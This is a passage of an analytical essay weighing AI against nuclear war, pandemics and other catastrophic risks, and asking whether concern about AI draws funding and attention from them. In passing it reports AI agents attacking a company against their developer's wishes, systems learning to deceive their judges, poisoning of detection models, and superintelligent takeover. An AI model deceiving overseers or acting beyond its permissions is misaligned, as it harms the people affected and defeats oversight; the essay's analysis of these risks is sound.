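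But nuclear arsenals and carbon emissions also result from choices, and RAND lists arms reductions and emission cuts as remedies in the same table as a pause in AI development. If anything, superintelligence should be easier to give up than nuclear weapons or fossil fuels, since nobody depends on it yet. People would lose its possible benefits, which Bostrom describes as enormous.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic restrictions for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that policies based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be more like electricity or the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on keeping AI from people who would misuse it. A ban could still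 stop the few companies that can build the next generation of models, but a government could not rely on it alone.

### No time to learn from mistakes

Perhaps the hardest objection concerns speed. People usually make technology safe by trial and error. In 2012 a fault in new trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day. Willis and colleagues use this example to show how fast automated systems can do damage. Other firms survived and could learn from the mistake, which would not be possible after an AI takeover that people were unable to reverse.

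Kapoor and colleagues expect more time than this. They think people and organisations will change more slowly than AI improves, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, for instance, but trials in patients still take years. They also doubt AI can yet carry out open-ended research into AI itself, because when they tested leading AI agents, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. The team plans to repeat the tests with better models.

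Their argument is convincing about drugs, which need approval from regulators and acceptance from doctors, but less so about attacks, which need neither. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait for any institution to adopt them. AI research inside a company also faces fewer outside checks than a new medicine, and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed suggests that some of this research is already accelerating. An AI system that cannot write an acceptable paper can still speed up the work of people who can.

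Still, nuclear war also allows no second attempt, so governments have learned about it mostly from near misses. After the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals. People could learn similar lessons about AI from incidents such as the one in July 2026, if companies report them and the next failure is also small enough to survive.

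### A speculative danger beside a demonstrated one

The opposite complaint is that the list gives AI too much weight. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities and pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, while no AI system has caused a catastrophe. Naming them together, as the Center for AI Safety's statement did in 2023, may make a speculative danger seem as well established as two proven ones. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, whom Willis and colleagues quote, argues that existing AI systems that harm people are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real".

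Her point is a good one about harms that are happening now, but it does not show how likely a future catastrophe is, because weak evidence of a danger is not evidence that the danger is small. Geologists have good reason to think a supereruption is unlikely in the next 30 years, since they have found traces of past ones and can estimate how often they happen. Nobody has a comparable reason to think an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

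How far a lack of evidence should reassure us depends on how likely we would have been to find some. Suppose a person gives a 10% chance that a danger is real, and then a search for signs of it finds nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of detecting a real danger, the probability should fall to

(0.1 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If the search had only a 10% chance of detecting it, the probability should fall to

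(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9.1%

The search for large asteroids is closer to the first case, because astronomers know what to look for and where. Tests of today's AI models are closer to the second, at least as a guide to systems that don't exist yet. They can detect a dangerous ability that a model already has, but they can't show what a much more capable successor would do.

This reasoning explains why someone who starts at 10% should not drop to zero, but it does not justify starting at 10%. If it did, a government would have to plan for every imaginable disaster that nobody could rule out. A danger needs some positive evidence to get onto the list. For AI, this evidence includes the surveys of researchers, the experiments in which systems learned to deceive their judges, and the agents that attacked a company against their developer's wishes. That seems enough to put AI on the list,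 but not to show that it should be the largest entry.

Requiring proof of global catastrophe would also count against some of the other risks on the list. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do to cities, but the claim that a nuclear war could starve billions rests on disputed models of the smoke it would produce. Willis and colleagues found little evidence for assessing the risk of an engineered pandemic. A list limited to proven global catastrophes would leave out much of what governments most want to prevent. Stating the quality of the evidence beside each risk, as RAND did, is a better way to avoid implying that the risks are equal.

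### Defences that work whatever the cause

People who disagree about AI can still agree on some defences. Stockpiled masks help in a natural pandemic and in one that somebody started with a chatbot's advice. Secure software keeps out criminals, spies and runaway AI agents. Willis and colleagues recommend combining measures like these, which reduce many risks at once, with specialised ones such as deflecting asteroids, which have little other use. They note that evacuation plans would help after a small asteroid impact, the eruption of a volcano such as Yellowstone, or a limited nuclear attack.

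They give a more detailed example for solar storms, which can damage electricity grids. High-voltage transformers take a long time to make, so a country could keep spares. It could also build small local grids that work when the main one fails. Both measures would also help after a cyberattack on the power supply, whether or not the attackers used AI.

Food reserves can also carry people through different kinds of disaster, such as a pandemic that stops transport or an attack that shuts down ports. They would run out during a nuclear winter that ruined harvests for years, so groups such as ALLFED also study other ways to produce food.

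Governments also need people to believe their warnings. Willis and colleagues note that mistrust of vaccines has made pandemics harder to fight. AI may worsen mistrust by producing convincing fakes. During Argentina's 2023 presidential election, one campaign made a fake video of the opposing candidate explaining how a market in human organs would work. A fake evacuation order during an emergency could do far more harm, so warning systems need to let people check that a message is genuine.

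The Act takes much the same approach. The U.S. Code requires planners to assume that a disaster has knocked out several kinds of essential infrastructure, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy elsewhere to help much. It also calls for them to improve supplies of critical goods and prepare public alerts. A plan that worked under those conditions would be useful after a war, a pandemic or an AI-enabled attack.

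Kapoor and colleagues make this kind of resilience central to AI policy. They favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider resilience the most neglected part. They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle in society, and note that some of the industry's harshest critics share this expectation and so focus on slowing AI down.

A rough calculation shows why common defences appeal to someone who is unsure about AI. Suppose these defences would prevent no AI takeovers but 20% of all other catastrophes, while an AI safety programme that costs the same would prevent 30% of takeovers and 10% of the other catastrophes that AI helps to cause. The numbers below are invented and leave out the small overlaps between risks.

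| | If AI is not very dangerous | If AI is very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes unrelated to AI | 6% | 6% |
| Older dangers made worse by AI | 2% | 4% |
| AI takeover | 0% | 10% |
| Reduction from common defences | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Reduction from AI safety | 0.2 points | 3.4 points |

Common defences do almost the same amount of good in both worlds, while the value of AI safety work depends heavily on which world we live in. RAND's researchers recommend choosing measures that work well across many scenarios rather than looking for the single best one, and common defences fit that advice. But being reliable doesn't make them better, since someone who thought the two worlds equally likely would expect 1.8 points from either programme. Someone more worried about AI than that should prefer AI safety work.

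The political case is weaker than it looks, given the ignored pandemic warnings that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Private donors can get around some of this neglect by paying for spare masks or better sensors, but only a government can provide other defences, such as a national public alert system.

### What those defences would miss

Common defences protect people against physical harm and give them time to recover. They would do little against a loss of control that killed nobody. If a small group used obedient AI systems to rule the world permanently, food reserves would not free its subjects. Preventing such a takeover would require limits on who can command the most powerful AI systems. It would also require courts, legislatures and armies that refuse to cooperate with the group.

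Emergency measures such as stockpiles and alerts also would not stop people from gradually handing decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back. This might happen without an emergency, so nobody would have reason to use those measures. Willis and colleagues list the disempowerment of human decision-makers among the slower dangers that AI could worsen. The remedies they propose elsewhere in the assessment, such as keeping people responsible for high-risk decisions and being able to withdraw a system, are specific to AI and have to be in place beforehand.

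An unforeseen weapon could also defeat general preparations. Vaccines made quickly would help against many engineered viruses, but perhaps not against mirror bacteria that the immune system could not recognise. If such bacteria also killed crops, food reserves would only delay famine.

Some defences could fail because of AI. Operators of power stations and water plants have begun to use neural networks to detect cyberattacks. Willis and colleagues warn that an attacker could tamper with the training data so that such a network misses a later cyberattack, and cite research in which false examples making up 0.1% of the data corrupted a model. If thousands of plants relied on the same network, corrupting it could leave them all exposed. Keeping some older detection methods would reduce this risk, but would also mean more false alarms and require more staff.

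The largest gap in these shared defences is a superintelligence with its own aims. Secure computers, guarded laboratories and local power grids would make its task harder and might give people time to notice and shut it down. But if it could outthink the people who designed those defences, they might delay it only briefly, and there would be no recovery to plan for. In that case RAND's "not applicable" would be correct, and only work done before the system was switched on would be useful.

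## Whether talk of AI risk draws attention and money from other dangers

Food reserves and disease monitoring help against many disasters, but they need funding. Denkenberger wrote in 2025 that the main funder of his charity, ALLFED, had turned towards AI safety. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Washington Post article that reports a broader complaint, that people who fear AI obsess over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others".

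Showing that AI has gained support is not enough to prove displacement. Suppose that donors give $10 million a year to pandemic work and nothing to AI, and that five years later they give $12 million to pandemics and $48 million to AI. The share going to pandemics has dropped from 100% to 20%, yet pandemic researchers have more money than before. They may still have lost something, if the donors would have given them $20 million had nobody worried about AI. (These numbers are invented.)

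Nobody can observe a world without talk of AI risk, so the evidence has to be indirect. The best evidence would be a funder or researcher who stopped funding or studying another danger and gave AI as the reason. A fall in support for work on other dangers just as concern about AI rose would be weaker evidence, though it would count for more if the same donors were involved. If the fall began earlier, or has another documented cause, concern about AI probably didn't cause it.

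### Research

According to Jehn and colleagues, about a quarter of each year's publications on global catastrophic and existential risk concern AI, and nearly all the other groups of papers discuss it in part. Nuclear war does not form its own group, and they found surprisingly little on ecosystem collapse.

But the whole field has grown, from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. If a quarter of the 2023 documents were about AI, more than 110 were about something else, at least 11 times as many as in 2010. The groups' shares have also stayed fairly similar since then, although the researchers say elsewhere in the review that the emphasis on AI has increased.

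Jehn and colleagues found few papers on nuclear war largely because of how they searched. They looked for documents containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". Specialists have studied nuclear war since 1945, long before either phrase was common, and have their own literature. Jehn and colleagues say their search probably missed Xia's study of famine after a nuclear war, for example. It also missed one of Jehn's own papers, on growing seaweed to feed people after such a war, because the paper mentions neither phrase. They think ecosystem collapse may be missing for a similar reason, though they find its absence more striking.

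AI's share of this literature is a poor guide to its share of all the work on extreme dangers. Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the United Nations digital library that found a very different balance, with 69% of the mentions of existential hazards concerning nuclear war. Their own method also undercounts AI research, since much of the technical work appears on online forums and never reaches a journal.

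The review contains one probable case of displacement, but Covid caused it. In 2020 the number of papers on pandemics rose, while the number in every other group fell or stayed the same. The total across all groups fell, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had put their other subjects aside to work on the pandemic. They report no similar drop caused by AI.

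Their data end in July 2024, however, and papers often appear years after the research was funded, so a later loss of funding would not show up yet. Research on food security could be especially vulnerable because a small group writes most of the papers, and the closure of one organisation might end much of the work. Jehn works at ALLFED and has an interest in the matter, but he and his colleagues do not argue for less research on AI. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, supported their review.

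### The distraction argument

Many people who call existential risk a distraction have a different loss in mind. They think it draws attention away from the harm AI does already, through biased decisions, invasions of privacy and misinformation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning in steps:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves. It also helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to propose laws for AI that does not exist yet.
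2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI causes today.
3. So it distracts people from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about regulation, usually by playing down risks. Companies still respond to embarrassing failures in their current products. In 2024, Google withdrew an image generator that had produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

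Even if the first premise were true, the second would hold only if attention to one danger left less for the other. A law that forces companies to test their models might reveal both bias and dangerous abilities. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money cleaning the training data, which might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

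The researchers' examples show that politicians and companies have not forgotten present harms, but politicians might still have done more about those harms if nobody had talked about extinction. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so a critic would want evidence from other sources.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines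 in the style of The New York Times so that they would all read alike. Participants then rated AI's capabilities in the first experiment, the likelihood of various outcomes within ten years and their seriousness in the second, and all three in the third.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running multiple tests.

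| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Seriousness of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. That fall did not recur in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants, compared with 3,000 in Study 2. People in every Study 3 group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

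This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses straight afterwards, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. Participants could also give every harm a high rating, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments can debate only so many bills.

We can infer even less from the result about nuclear war or climate change, because the ratings all concerned what AI might do. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people how important they thought other issues in society were. Those answers would be more relevant here, but the article does not report them.

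### Whether people run out of worry

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in psychology, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more anxious about one threat, they become less anxious about others. Some studies found that concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession, as the hypothesis predicts.

Covid was a much harsher test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. In the second survey, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose Covid.

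People did change what they talked about. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets sent from Britain. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020, when 1.5% contained the word "covid".

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same contrast in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. One of the researchers was Elke Weber, whose earlier work introduced the hypothesis.

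If a pandemic that confined people to their homes did not reduce their worry about the climate, news about AI probably won't either. But Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which may not be true of engineered pathogens. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence for the hypothesis as mixed and cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

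News about AI is more likely to draw attention from other dangers. An editor who puts a story about rogue AI agents on the front page has less room there for one about arms control. That could matter if governments act on what is in the news, even when voters are as worried about nuclear war as before.

So far, though, AI takes up very little of the public's attention in the United States. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* records what Americans name each month as the country's most important problem. From March to September 2026, 1% named "advancement of computers/technology", which would include AI, in three of the months, and less than 0.5% did in the other four. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the cost of living.

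Hardly anyone named the other dangers either. In the same month, 2% mentioned war in general or the fear of it, 1% mentioned the environment, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned diseases. So few answers can have shifted from nuclear war or pandemics to AI. A poll like this measures what people think of first, and many people who would say they were worried about AI if asked may still name prices or immigration. The September poll began a week before Coxon resigned, so it captured little of the public reaction to his warning.

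### Why nuclear research lost its largest donor

Public opinion has little direct effect on private grants, which depend on a small number of foundations. If one of them changes its priorities, a whole field can shrink, as independent work on nuclear weapons did.

Private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues before the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, decided to leave the field. About $15 million of that came from MacArthur, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). The US government was spending $63.4 billion a year on its nuclear forces. Toma expected MacArthur's departure to drive experts out of the field, perhaps for good.

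The MacArthur Foundation was leaving the nuclear field just as other donors were becoming interested in AI, but it gave a reason unrelated to AI. Its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that the programme always had a time limit, and that a review had concluded it would not reach its goals in time. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* says the main goal was to end production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. The board no longer saw a "line of sight" to that goal.

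A foundation may not give all its reasons, but this one is believable. Countries were nowhere near giving up their bomb-grade uranium and plutonium. MacArthur was also ending other large programmes. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* counts four such closures within a few years and reports that grant recipients thought the nuclear field was suffering most.

The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question written for forecasters, gives yearly totals from a database of peace and security grants, which fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. Giving had therefore dropped by two-thirds before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 caused widespread alarm about AI. These totals are rough, because a large multi-year grant can inflate a single year's figure and the latest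 years may be incomplete.

AI might still help explain why nobody fully replaced MacArthur. In 2022 Toma predicted a gap of about $5 million a year once MacArthur's last grants ended, assuming that Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on extreme risks, would give around $10 million a year. In April 2025, a group of funders promised up to $10.2 million for work on nuclear dangers, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Carnegie committed up to $4 million of it over two years.

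The group's first grant round drew nearly 500 applications, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. The group awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the $68 million that its most promising applicants had requested. Longview gave these figures while appealing for donations, but they suggest that good projects went unfunded.

They don't show where the missing money went. A rich donor who might have replaced MacArthur could have funded AI safety or cancer research instead, or given nothing. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming relevance* argues that funding will stay low unless donors change their priorities or their expectations about impact. Competition from AI would fit that argument, but so would a belief that arms control no longer works.

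### Two more direct cases

Denkenberger attributes ALLFED's loss of funding to its main funder's shift to AI safety. Other researchers outside AI have also complained that funders are leaving organisations like theirs without money. These claims come from people who lost out, and a funder can have several reasons for ending a grant, including doubts about the work itself. Still, ALLFED's case is a much more likely example of AI drawing money from other risks than MacArthur's exit, because it involves a named cause and a single funder.

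Denkenberger put ALLFED's yearly needs at less than 1% of what effective altruists and rationalists give to AI safety. If the charity needed at least the $800,000 he was asking for, those donors must have been giving AI safety more than $80 million a year, well above the $47 million that all private donors once gave to nuclear issues. A donor could therefore have rescued ALLFED by redirecting money from AI safety without noticeably slowing AI safety research. Whether the money would have done more good at ALLFED depends on what the next dollar would achieve in each field.

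In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, explaining that it thought such AI might arrive soon. It kept its older advice on other problems online. The decision moved effort, mainly talent, towards AI. A student who might once have read a new guide to preventing pandemics may now find one about AI policy.

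Nobody knows how many careers 80,000 Hours has changed by shifting its focus toward AI. Some readers would have chosen AI anyway, and others may go into biosecurity because they fear what AI could do with a virus. The staff made the shift because they believed people could do more good by working on AI. Critics who call it a mistake have to show that this belief was wrong, as well as that other causes lost support.

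These cases help to show that the distraction argument would apply to nuclear war or famine only if the same donor or organisation supported both that cause and AI work, had a limited budget, and moved part of it because of AI, and if nobody else made up the loss. ALLFED meets the first three conditions if Denkenberger is right, and its appeal for money suggests a real danger that nobody else would make up the loss. MacArthur does not meet the third, because it cut its nuclear programme for a reason other than AI.

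### Whether fear of AI brings in money

People who worry about AI often reply that their concern helps other causes. Someone who fears that a chatbot will help a terrorist make a virus has a new reason to pay for defences against all epidemics, and a government that fears AI hackers may finally secure the computers that run its water supply.

Some donors support work on both AI risk and other dangers. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes technology founders and investors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who pay for research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. As a group, they also fund pandemic preparedness and vaccine development. This doesn't show that fear of AI led them to do so, because people who worry about catastrophes in general might have funded both kinds of work from the start.

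One commitment Observer mentions is a poor example of this effect. The Gates Foundation and Anthropic have committed $200 million to programmes that use Anthropic's Claude models to screen possible vaccines and help health workers and farmers. The programmes may save many lives, but the commitment comes from hope about what AI can do, and little of it seems aimed at preventing a global catastrophe.

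A better example is the Hewlett Foundation (2026), which gave $10 million for the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Its president, Amber Miller, wrote that much of America's critical infrastructure is deeply vulnerable and that its protection is "dangerously under-resourced". One recipient, Sentinel Bio, works on biosecurity. But at least 13 organisations shared the money, so an equal share would have been at most about $770,000. Sentinel Bio may have received much less, since the major grants went to Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University.

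Nuclear work has also gained a little from donors who take AI seriously. Longview and another member of the 2025 group, Founders Pledge, have ties to effective altruism. If Carnegie pays its full $4 million, the other members will provide up to $6.2 million over two years, or $3.1 million a year. Even if all of that came from people who first became interested in catastrophes because of AI, it would replace only about a fifth of MacArthur's old $15 million a year. Longview's own plan for $10 million a year would have replaced two-thirds, but the two amounts may overlap, so they can't simply be added.

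So the reply is plausible, but the traceable sums are small. Biosecurity is the hardest case to judge, because grants like Hewlett's combine it with AI and national security. Without a yearly total for biosecurity alone, neither side can show whether AI has brought the field more money than it has taken away.

Any benefit to work on other dangers should also depend on which danger it addresses. Fear of AI is a reason to spend more on biosecurity and cybersecurity, but a much weaker reason to prepare for a volcanic eruption that ruins harvests, because AI does not make eruptions more likely. ALLFED could argue that AI might help start a nuclear war and that survivors would need food, but a donor who thinks AI will kill everyone within ten years may see little point in storing it.
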